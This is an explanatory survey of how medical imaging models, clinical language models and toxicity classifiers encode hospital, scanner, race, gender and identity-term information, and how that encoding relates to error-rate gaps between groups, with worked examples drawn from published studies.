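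Base rates can link encoding to errors in two ways. First, disease status is weak evidence of group membership. In the MIMIC-CXR data that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of scans from White patients show effusion, against 16% from Black patients, so the yes-or-no answers of a perfect effusion detector would separate the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.55. That is far too low to explain the probe scores for race. Second, and probably more important, a model that recognises race can apply the base rates when it scores an image. Suppose an X-ray gives no evidence for or against effusion. The model would give it a score of 0.27 for a White patient and 0.16 for a Black patient, and a threshold of 0.2 would flag only the White patient. Such a model could be well calibrated in both groups and still miss more effusions in Black patients.

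Age can create a racial gap in a model that does not use race. Black patients in both X-ray collections are younger on average, and disease models place younger patients closer to "No Finding". When Yang and colleagues balanced their test set by age, race and disease rate, some gaps shrank, including the racial gap for "No Finding", but significant gaps remained for other combinations.

Neither this balancing nor the resampling by Glocker and colleagues accounted for how staff took the images. The share of portable X-rays may differ by age or race, so a model's reliance on signs of a portable scanner could cause both a performance gap between demographic groups and a higher probe score for group membership.

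## Hospitals, scanners and image sources

A network can recognise where an image came from more easily than it can recognise most facts about the patient. The scanner's detector, exposure settings and software affect the whole image, and do so in much the same way for every patient. The visible signs of age, sex or race vary more, because people in the same group have different bodies.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network to identify where each image was taken. It correctly classified 99.95% of new images from NIH and 99.98% from Mount Sinai. This implies an AUROC above 0.999 for distinguishing the two hospitals,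 compared with the 0.986 for sex and 0.951 for race that Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker measured in MIMIC-CXR.

Some traces of the hospital are easy to find, such as the small metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, which differ between hospitals. But the network could also identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

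Traces also differ between departments within a hospital. A second network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so air looked white. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they went through the images by hand.

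Dataset publishers also leave traces in the images. Rafferty and Rajan trained a classifier that told public chest X-ray collections apart almost perfectly, and they point out that the publishers shrank the images and adjusted their contrast in different ways before release. A model that identifies images as coming from Stanford may therefore be partly detecting how the publisher processed the files.

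### How a hospital becomes a shortcut

Recognising the hospital affects a disease model's predictions when the disease is more common at that hospital than at others. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. A model that recognised the hospital and used nothing else in the image would score every Mount Sinai X-ray 0.342 and every NIH X-ray 0.012.

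About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. Suppose a rule scores X-rays only by hospital, with Mount Sinai higher. In about 73% of random pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray is from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both come from the same hospital and have the same score, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.13, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule and got 0.861. Within either hospital, its AUROC is 0.5.

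A real network also uses the lungs, and the hospital then changes how much evidence it needs to flag an X-ray. Suppose a certain shadow is five times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in X-rays without it. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia before considering the shadow are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52. The shadow raises them to 2.6, a probability of 72%. At NIH, it raises the odds from 0.012 to 0.06, a probability of 6%. With a threshold of 0.5, the model therefore flags an X-ray with this shadow only at Mount Sinai. For an X-ray to be flagged at NIH, it would need a sign about 82 times as common with pneumonia as without, compared with about twice as common at Mount Sinai.

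As with race and effusion, correct probabilities still lead to unequal errors, with more missed pneumonia at NIH and more false alarms at Mount Sinai. Training produces this behaviour because it lowers the average error on the pooled data. The probabilities become wrong once the link between hospital and disease changes, for instance if a clinic with mostly healthy patients starts using Mount Sinai's scanners.

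Zech and colleagues found signs of this in a network trained on images from both hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well on their own images, with 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH. Pooling the data hardly improved pneumonia detection at either hospital, and much of the high combined score came from telling the hospitals apart.

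They then tested the mechanism directly by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUROC on both hospitals combined | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
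| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The left-hand scores rise as the hospital becomes more informative, whichever hospital has the disease, which is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The network trained on the natural mix of both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the networks trained on a single hospital (0.725 and 0.756). The shortcut therefore clearly inflated the test score on data from the training hospitals, but there is no evidence in the natural data that it made the network worse elsewhere.

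The hospitals also labelled their images differently. Mount Sinai labelled pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which NIH did less readily. Recognising a Mount Sinai image therefore helps a network predict the label partly because of this difference in labelling policy.

### Medical centres in pathology models

Pathology has the same problem, but worse. Laboratories cut tissue into thin slices, stain them (usually purple and pink) and scan them. The colors in the image depend on the stain recipe, the batch and the scanner. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) includes images of the same kind of tissue from different Dutch hospitals, and those from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen.

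de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how far this shapes the representations of ten foundation models. They used 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types from five centres. For each patch they took the 50 nearest neighbours in the representation and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. The robustness index is the first total divided by the second. If 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75.

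Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Two random patches in this dataset share a cancer type 21% of the time and a centre equally often, so features with no information about either would score 1. The index therefore has to be read alongside accuracy. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's features correctly identified the centre for 99.3% of patches and the cancer type for 83%.

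De Jong and colleagues also linked the encoding of the centre to particular errors. They classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its neighbours in feature space, then examined the neighbours that had led to wrong answers. If the centre played no part, one in five of these misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is more informative than a correlation between encoding and error rates across models, because it identifies the examples behind each error. However, the result depends on a classifier that uses only proximity, and one that learns weights for the features could give less weight to those that carry the centre.

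A later benchmark, PathoROB, uses a version of the index with a maximum of 1, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), 20 foundation models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB, and models with more training data tended to score higher. Standardising stain colours and correcting features for centre differences, even in combination, did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

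In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on ten models before and after extra training meant to make the features less sensitive to scanner and stain. The table includes five of the ten models to show the range. Its middle columns give the models' scores on the benchmark's three datasets before the extra training.

| Model | Several cancers (TCGA) | Lymph nodes (Camelyon) | Oesophagus (Tolkach) | Average | Average after extra training |
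|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| UNI2-h | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The lymph-node images come from five Dutch hospitals. When Filiot and colleagues clustered the images by their Phikon-v2 features, the clusters matched the hospitals fairly well and were unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer. Images from the three hospitals with the same scanner model formed a single cloud, while images from the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate clouds. The three hospitals had separate laboratories, so the scanner probably affected this model's features more than the stain did.

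After the extra training, the groups matched the cancer instead, although none of the five hospitals had contributed images to that training. The average score on 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Filiot and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such models, report no trade-off. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a similar method that raised the index for every model, but on TCGA a patch's neighbours then shared its class slightly less often. The method may therefore lose some useful information.

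In radiology, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared 18 public models by which images each one placed close together. On average, two models shared fewer than one of an X-ray's ten nearest neighbours. Their agreement depended more on the source dataset and the view than on the medical findings. This suggests that origin and view organise these representations more than disease does, though agreement between models is only an indirect measure of what each one encodes.

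### The sources of HAM10000

HAM10000 combines images from a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia, with three collections from the Medical University of Vienna. The Queensland images come from handheld dermatoscopes, magnifiers with a built-in light. The Vienna collections are recent digital photographs, scans of older film slides, and images from MoleMax, a camera system for monitoring moles over time. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler give the diagnoses for each source in the description they published with the dataset. The last column counts actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, which can precede invasive cancer, as malignant.

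| Source | Images | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland practice | 2,259 | 41% |
| Vienna, recent photographs | 3,363 | 27% |
| Vienna, scanned film slides | 439 | 16% |
| Vienna, MoleMax | 3,954 | 0.7% |

These differences come from how the images were collected. People visit a skin cancer practice with suspicious lesions, while most of the MoleMax images show ordinary moles that clinicians judged benign because they had not changed between visits.

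Ranking all 10,015 images by source alone, with Queensland first and MoleMax last, gives an AUROC of 0.78 for malignancy. A classifier that identified only the image source could reach that score. This does not show that any trained classifier uses this shortcut, but a high score on a random HAM10000 test set cannot rule it out, because the test set has the same mix of sources. Testing within one source, or on a source left out of training, would be more informative. The sources could also contribute to the age difference in base rates if patients whose moles were monitored were younger than the others.

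### Acquisition and demographic gaps

The way staff take an image can create a gap in error rates between demographic groups even if the model cannot tell the groups apart. In the invented effusion example from the first section, the model missed 14% of effusions on portable images and 30% on fixed-scanner images at a shared threshold. Suppose 70% of the effusions in group A appear on portable images, but only 40% of those in group B. The model then misses 0.7 × 14% + 0.3 × 30%, or 19%, of the effusions in group A and 24% of those in group B. If developers instead set a separate threshold for each machine type so that the model misses 20% of effusions on both, it also misses 20% in each group.

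*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) tested this kind of remedy on real X-rays. Technical factors such as the view contributed heavily to a network's ability to predict race, according to the summary in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026). *RadDiff* (2026) says that acquisition made some racial groups look less abnormal to a model. Lotter reduced the racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each view, without changing the model.

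*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the racial gap remains when hospital and view are held fixed. It compared White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert using 117 classifiers, one for each pairing of nine foundation models with 13 findings. Each classifier used the same threshold for all patients.

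In the pooled results, differences between hospitals can look like differences between racial groups. Among patients without a collapsed lung, one classifier wrongly reported one in 34% of X-rays from Asian patients and 11% of X-rays from Hispanic patients. But every Hispanic patient in the test set came from the Boston hospital, and 77% of the Asian patients came from Stanford. Across all classifiers, the median gap between the highest and lowest false positive rates was 21 percentage points in the pooled data, 12 within Boston and 6 within Stanford.

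When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital and view, the racial gap in false positive rates was still significant for 102 of the 117 classifiers. When they also matched patients by age band, the number fell to 88. Neither hospital showed a significant racial gap in AUROC, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. The pattern also appeared in classifiers built on an untrained network with random weights, so a shared threshold can affect racial groups differently even when the network has learned nothing about race or medicine.

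These results limit Lotter's explanation but don't refute it. Lotter reported only that the gap shrank, and studied underdiagnosis, whereas the consistent gap in the later study concerned false alarms for specific findings. Gaps in missed findings were significant for at most six of the 117 classifiers in any of the within-hospital comparisons. View is also a coarse description of acquisition, since two X-rays with the same view can differ in exposure, machine and the patient's posture.

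Sutariya and Petersen tried removing traces from the image instead. They trained disease models on frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert as well. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUROC of a race probe on CheXpert from 0.62 to 0.59, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. Blacking out everything outside the lungs lowered it further, to 0.57, but diagnostic AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. Cropping reduced the average racial gap in diagnostic AUROC from 0.078 to 0.068, while blacking out left it almost unchanged at 0.079, despite removing more racial information.

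Image processing alone can also change demographic gaps in error rates. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) added noise to CheXpert images to imitate a low radiation dose, restored them with AI and gave them to an unchanged disease classifier. The classifier's average AUROC changed by only about 1%. The gap in error rates between men and women grew significantly in eight of 36 combinations of finding and restoration method, and did not shrink significantly in any. The gap between age groups had four significant increases and eight significant decreases. Most of the changes were modest, but some reached about five percentage points. Since the classifier and the patients stayed the same, the noise and restoration must have caused these changes.

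### When a model should keep sources apart

Models often need to separate X-rays by view. On a frontal X-ray of someone standing, fluid around the lung (an effusion) fills the sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm. A lateral X-ray can show smaller amounts, which collect at the back. If the patient is lying down, the fluid spreads out behind the lung and may appear only as a faint haze. A model that treated these images alike would miss many effusions, so a good representation can place frontal and lateral images of the same disease far apart.

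The same applies to the direction of the beam. Portable machines usually send it from front to back, which leaves the heart further from the detector and enlarges its shadow. A heart that looks enlarged may therefore be normal, and a model can only correct for this if it can detect the beam's direction.

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) offers a rule of thumb that whether a model should use such information depends on whether the link between group and disease would still exist in an unbiased version of the setting where the model will be used. The effect of projection on apparent heart size would persist because it follows from geometry. The difference in pneumonia rates between NIH and Mount Sinai would not hold at a third hospital. The data alone cannot show whether a link is legitimate or spurious, because both kinds can produce identical statistics.

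A link can also hold everywhere and still be of little use. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. A model that detects chest drains would do well at any hospital that uses them, but it would identify patients who are already diagnosed and could miss new patients in the emergency department.

A model can separate groups of images for a legitimate reason and still perform worse on one of them. In mammography, technicians usually take one image of each breast from above and one at an angle. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports that a model's sensitivity was 6.35% lower on the angled images in one dataset, with no significant difference in another. If a disease is harder to see in one view, even the best possible model will make more errors on that view, and making the two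 views' representations more alike would not restore the missing detail.

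## Patient groups in clinical notes

Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the part of an X-ray that reveals a patient's race. A clinical note may state the patient's race in words that are easy to delete, but the rest of the note can still reveal the patient's group. It may describe illnesses and circumstances that are more common in that group, and clinicians may write differently about the group's members.

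An invented nursing note about a married woman contains all three:

> 58-year-old African-American woman with sickle cell disease, admitted with chest pain. Active in her Baptist church. Difficult stick, IV placed on fourth attempt. Demanding at times, claims pain is 10 out of 10. Family members at bedside.

Deleting "African-American" removes only the explicit mention of race. Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder far more common in Black patients, and the Baptist church are still clues to it. The nurse also chose the words "demanding" and "claims", where another nurse might have written that the patient asks for pain relief and reports severe pain.

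Several weak clues in a patient's notes can together be stronger evidence of race. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared nursing notes about Black and White patients at the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data and at Columbia University Medical Center in New York. In Boston, "difficult stick" (veins that are hard to get a needle into) appeared in the notes of 2.4% of Black patients and 1.1% of White patients. "Family members" appeared for 22% of married Black women and 14% of married White women. In New York, "demanding" appeared for 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. If 10% of patients are Black, roughly the share in Boston, and the three clues are independent, finding all three raises the chance that the patient is Black from 10% to about 48%. The clues probably overlap, which would lower that figure, but the calculation also leaves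 out sickle cell disease.

### Recovering race from redacted notes

Adam and colleagues deleted words such as "Black", "African-American", "White" and "Caucasian" from the notes of about 28,000 patients in Boston and 30,000 in New York. They then trained classifiers to predict the race that patients had reported. The best one had an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. An earlier attempt on MIMIC had reached only 0.62, but it had merged all non-White patients into one group. These are some of the words that helped most:

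| Kind of clue | Pointing to a Black patient | Pointing to a White patient |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle, hypertension, asthma | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Religion or origin | Baptist, Bible | Russian, kosher, Hebrew |
| Skin | Mongolian (a bluish birthmark) | reddened, pale, bruising |
| Family | members | husband, spouse |

When the researchers also deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUROC in Boston was still 0.73.

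The patients' circumstances are hard to separate from the clinicians' habits. White women in the data were more likely to be married, which partly explains why the word "husband" appeared more often in their notes. Yet even among married women, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. Redness and bruising are harder to see on dark skin, so nurses may have overlooked them in Black patients, although the study could not establish this. If they did, those patients' notes lack medical information, and a model could miss more illness in Black patients without using race.

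Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. The model would also have scored about 50% on these notes, because the researchers had chosen four that it classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was undecided. The physicians' score is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between people and models than it appears.

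A simulation showed how racial information in redacted notes can affect decisions. The researchers took the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and assigned an invented condition that called for treatment to half the patients in each group. They then invented treatment records in which Black patients with the condition received the treatment less often. A model trained on these records reproduced part of the bias. A 10-point gap in the records led to a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to a gap of nearly 10 points. Because the condition was equally common in both groups, the model could reproduce the bias only by using racial information in the notes, and this information did harm only because the treatment records were biased.

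### Error rates by group and illness

An error-rate gap can also arise without any such information. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) used notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether 25,879 MIMIC patients would die in hospital. The model used the frequencies of 10,000 common words and had an AUROC of 0.81. Its error was lowest for Hispanic patients and highest for patients whose ethnicity the hospital recorded as "Other". White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but very different errors, so base rates do not explain that difference.

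Within some illnesses, error rates differed widely across the ethnic groups, from 12% to 30% for cancer patients and from 5% to 20% for heart patients. Chance may account for part of these ranges. Only about 570 patients were Asian, so the test set, a fifth of the data, would contain about 114 of them, and only some of those had cancer. The rates also combine missed deaths with false alarms.

Chen and colleagues split each group's average error into three parts:

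error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same notes. Bias comes from a model type that is too simple to match that best model, and variance from the accidents of which patients were in the training data. The gap between groups A and B is then

|(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|

None of these terms requires the model to recognise the group. If notes about one group leave out something that predicts death, predictions for that group have more noise, which only better information can reduce. Training on more patients reduces variance. Chen and colleagues described a group's error with n training examples as αn^(−β) + δ, where the first term shrinks as n grows and δ stays the same. Some of the differences in error between ethnic groups shrank with more data.

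### Encoding and errors in one model

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) measured both encoding and error rates. They further trained SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, on MIMIC-III notes and then froze it. They trained small classifiers on its representations, together with each patient's age and severity scores. The 57 tasks were predicting death in hospital, predicting 28 disease labels from all of a patient's notes, and predicting the same 28 labels from the first note only.

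False negative rates differed significantly between men and women in 13 tasks, and in eight of them the classifier missed fewer cases among men. At the 5% significance level, about three of 57 tests would show a significant difference by chance. After a correction for multiple testing, six differences remained significant, and in most of them the classifier missed fewer cases among women. The study therefore does not support the claim that these classifiers generally work better for men.

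To reduce the encoding of gender, the researchers used adversarial training against a gender-predicting network, as in DANN. A new probe still predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.87, down from 0.92. The number of tasks with a significant gap in false negatives fell from 13 to 9, before correction, while the number for false positives stayed at 20. Since most of the information about gender remained, this experiment cannot show how removing it would affect the gaps.

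The study also compared English speakers, about 84% of the patients, with speakers of other languages. Clinicians wrote all the notes in English, so the model did not have to process another language. Before correction, false negative rates differed in seven tasks, and in five of them the classifier missed fewer cases among patients who spoke another language. It also flagged these patients more often in 15 of the 17 tasks with a significant difference in flagging, and raised more false alarms among them in eight of the nine with a significant difference in false alarms. One would expect this pattern if the shared threshold were in effect more lenient for them, or if they had more of the diagnoses.

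Only one gap in false negatives remained significant after correction, and it favoured English speakers. The higher rate of flagging was more robust, with 14 significant differences, all in the same direction. Adversarial training against language did not help. It raised the number of gaps in false negatives that were significant after correction from one to five. These counts are a crude measure, because a small change can push a gap across the significance threshold.

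### Filling in blanks with ClinicalBERT

Other studies examine a language model's word predictions instead of training it to diagnose patients. ClinicalBERT learned from MIMIC-III notes by predicting hidden words from the rest of the sentence. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tested whether those predictions change when a sentence names a different group.

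The audit used 98 sentences from MIMIC-III, such as one about a patient who "became [blank]" when staff tried to reposition them. Soetan inserted eight descriptions into each sentence, combining White, Black, Hispanic or Asian with male or female. White men served as the reference. For words about behaviour and cooperation, the score was

log P(word | sentence, group) − log P(word | sentence, White man)

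If the model gives "agitated" a probability of 0.02 for a White man and 0.01 for a Black man, the score is log 0.5, or −0.69. For words about patients' own decisions, such as "agreed", the audit compared the probabilities directly. A paired test then checked whether the difference was consistent across sentences. The audit lists 17 significant differences:

| Word | Less likely than for White men | More likely than for White men |
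|---|---|---|
| agitated | Black men, Black women | Hispanic men, Asian men |
| confused | Hispanic men, Hispanic women | |
| refused | Hispanic men, Black women, White women | |
| requested | Black men, Black women | Asian women |
| agreed | Black men, Black women | |
| declined | Black men, Black women | |
| presented | | Black women |

The p-values imply that each test used only about five to 20 sentences. Soetan reports that all 17 differences survive a correction for multiple testing, but the weakest have a p-value of 0.050 and could survive only if the correction left out the non-significant comparisons. If Soetan tested every listed word for all seven groups, about three differences survive: the lower probability of "requested" for Black men and women, and of "agreed" for Black women.

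Soetan also concludes that most of the bias comes from the model rather than its training data. For example, "refused" was about twice as frequent in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. According to the audit, 21 of 32 significant findings contradict the word frequencies in this way. But its tables contain only 17 significant findings, and the comparison includes differences that were not significant.

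The word counts are also very small. The published rates for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which implies a sample of about 2,100 words. The rates for Black patients imply about 13,000 words and 20 uses of "refused". Another problem is that notes seldom state race. ClinicalBERT could learn what follows the word "Black" only from notes that contain it, and those may differ from other notes about Black patients.

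Even a reliable association of this kind does not establish a gap in error rates, because filling in the blank involves no correct diagnosis or decision threshold. A classifier built on ClinicalBERT would learn its own weights for the representation, so its predictions might or might not depend on the association. Finding out would require testing the classifier on patients with known diagnoses and comparing false negative rates between groups, as Zhang and colleagues did with their model.

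### Changing the group inside a model

Few studies of clinical text models measure both how strongly a model encodes a group and how often it makes errors on that group. The closest recent work changes the encoded group inside a language model and records how the model's answers change.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, tested OLMo, an openly available model. They copied the internal activity produced by "The patient is Female" or "The patient is Male" into the model while it processed summaries of real hospital stays. All the patients had anxiety, and for this test the researchers replaced gendered words with neutral ones. OLMo classified patients as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the inserted activity came from the female sentence. The same method gave an 8.3-point difference between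 Black and White, though this difference varied widely with the wording of the question. Information about gender was concentrated in a few middle layers, while information about race was more spread out.

The summaries had no true label for depression, so these shifts are not error rates. In a second test, where the correct diagnosis was known, changing the encoded gender moved that diagnosis by an average of 0.24 places in the model's ranked list, and changing race moved it by 0.08. Each result comes from a single teaching case.

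Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. In two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, they looked for the feature that best predicted patients' race from MIMIC-III discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mention race. That feature had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

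The researchers then amplified the feature and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 points in the larger one. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason.

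Removing the race information had far less effect than amplifying it. In five more realistic tests, such as finding evidence for a diagnosis in a patient's notes, both models gave different scores to otherwise identical Black and White patients. Switching off the race features changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial difference in four of the five tests. Removing a feature is a better guide to how much a model normally depends on it than amplifying it, which shows that the feature can drive an answer. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts.

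Demographic information can also persist in the text a model writes. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a simple classifier based on word frequencies inferred demographic groups from generated hospital summaries better than chance, although most summarisation methods rarely named a racial group. The likely clues were other illnesses, social history, medications and patterns of care. The clinicians' own summaries contained the same clues, so reducing the demographic information in a model's representation does not necessarily remove it from the output.

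### Swapping demographic details

A simpler test changes the text but not the model. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six language models 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam. They asked each question once without an added description and six times with an opening that described a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". Of the 5,400 answers with an opening, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the answer without one.

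This figure does not isolate the effect of race or sex. The opening sometimes contradicted the case, as when "a 45-year-old white male" preceded a description of a 25-year-old woman. The models also ran at a setting that makes their answers vary randomly, and the study does not report how often repeating a question changed the answer. The least accurate model changed its answers most and the most accurate one changed them least, which could reflect either random variation or real sensitivity to the description.

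A swap test measures what the model writes, while a probe or a distance between representations measures its internal state. A count of changed answers therefore misses any group difference that leaves the answer the same. For this reason, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also compared the models' explanations, which could shift even when the answer did not. A changed answer is not always an error, since the model may have moved from a wrong answer to the right one. Because the test changes only the explicit mention of the group, it cannot detect how a model responds to a diagnosis of sickle cell disease or to a nurse's choice of the word "demanding".

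## Identity terms, dialect and language in toxicity classifiers

Clinical notes seldom state a patient's race, but online comments often name the groups they discuss, so a toxicity classifier can detect a group from a single word. In Civil Comments, some of these words are strong evidence that a comment is toxic. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released the dataset with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* and counted how many comments about each group raters judged toxic.

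| Comments that mention | Number | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Any group or none (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

The figures for individual groups may not hold for news comments in general. Raters recorded identities for only about 450,000 comments, and the researchers used earlier models to pick some of these so that identity content would appear often.

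### How a mention becomes evidence

Mentioning an identity group can change how much other evidence a classifier needs to flag a comment as toxic, as the hospital could in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data. Suppose a certain phrase is four times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, whatever group the comment mentions. The phrase raises the probability of toxicity from 8% to 26% across the whole dataset, but from 28% to 61% in comments that mention gay people. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier flags a comment containing the phrase only if the comment also mentions gay people.

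Many toxic comments about gay people attack them, but people who defend gay people or describe themselves as gay use the same words. A classifier that treats those words as signs of toxicity may make fewer errors overall while flagging more harmless comments about gay people. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) studied comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and traced this bias to imbalances in the training data.

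Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, provides some evidence that the imbalance is a cause. Its developers added harmless training comments to even out the toxic share for certain identity words, and Borkan and colleagues compared the original classifier with the corrected one. Most of the added comments were short, and on short comments scores improved for most groups, but not for those with no added harmless comments, such as Black and Asian people. The two versions may have differed in other ways, but a general improvement would not explain why scores for those groups did not improve.

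### Borkan's measures

An identity term can raise the toxicity scores of comments that mention a group without making the classifier worse at ranking those comments against each other. Borkan and colleagues therefore compare each group with the "background", all comments that do not mention it. Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the group. BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC, which Surana also uses, compare those comments with the background.

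Here are invented scores for eleven comments:

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |
| About the group | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.30 |

Both toxic comments about the group score higher than all the harmless comments in the group and in the background, so the subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are both 1. The BPSN AUC is only 0.67, because the background's toxic comment outscores the group's harmless one in six of the nine pairs. Avoiding all errors would therefore require separate thresholds for the group and the background. A single threshold of 0.45 catches every toxic comment but flags two of the three harmless comments about the group. Raising it to 0.78 clears those two but misses two of the three toxic comments in the background.

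Smaller shifts may leave all three AUCs near 1. To detect them, Borkan and colleagues compare comments that have the same true label:

average equality gap = ½ − P

The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and is zero if neither side tends to score higher. In the example, a harmless background comment outscores a harmless comment about the group in one of nine pairs, so the gap is 0.5 − 0.11, or 0.39. If the averages match and the toxic and harmless scores don't overlap, none of these measures detects that a group's scores are more spread out than the background's.

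Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to Perspective using 77,000 simple sentences that they generated from templates with 50 identity terms.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, corrected version | Equality gap on harmless sentences, first / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 / 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 / 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 / 0.41 |
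| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 / 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 / 0.32 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence with another term. The correction removed most of these ranking errors, but harmless sentences with the listed terms still scored higher than other harmless sentences. On real comments of all lengths, the two versions differed little.

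### Testing which words a classifier uses

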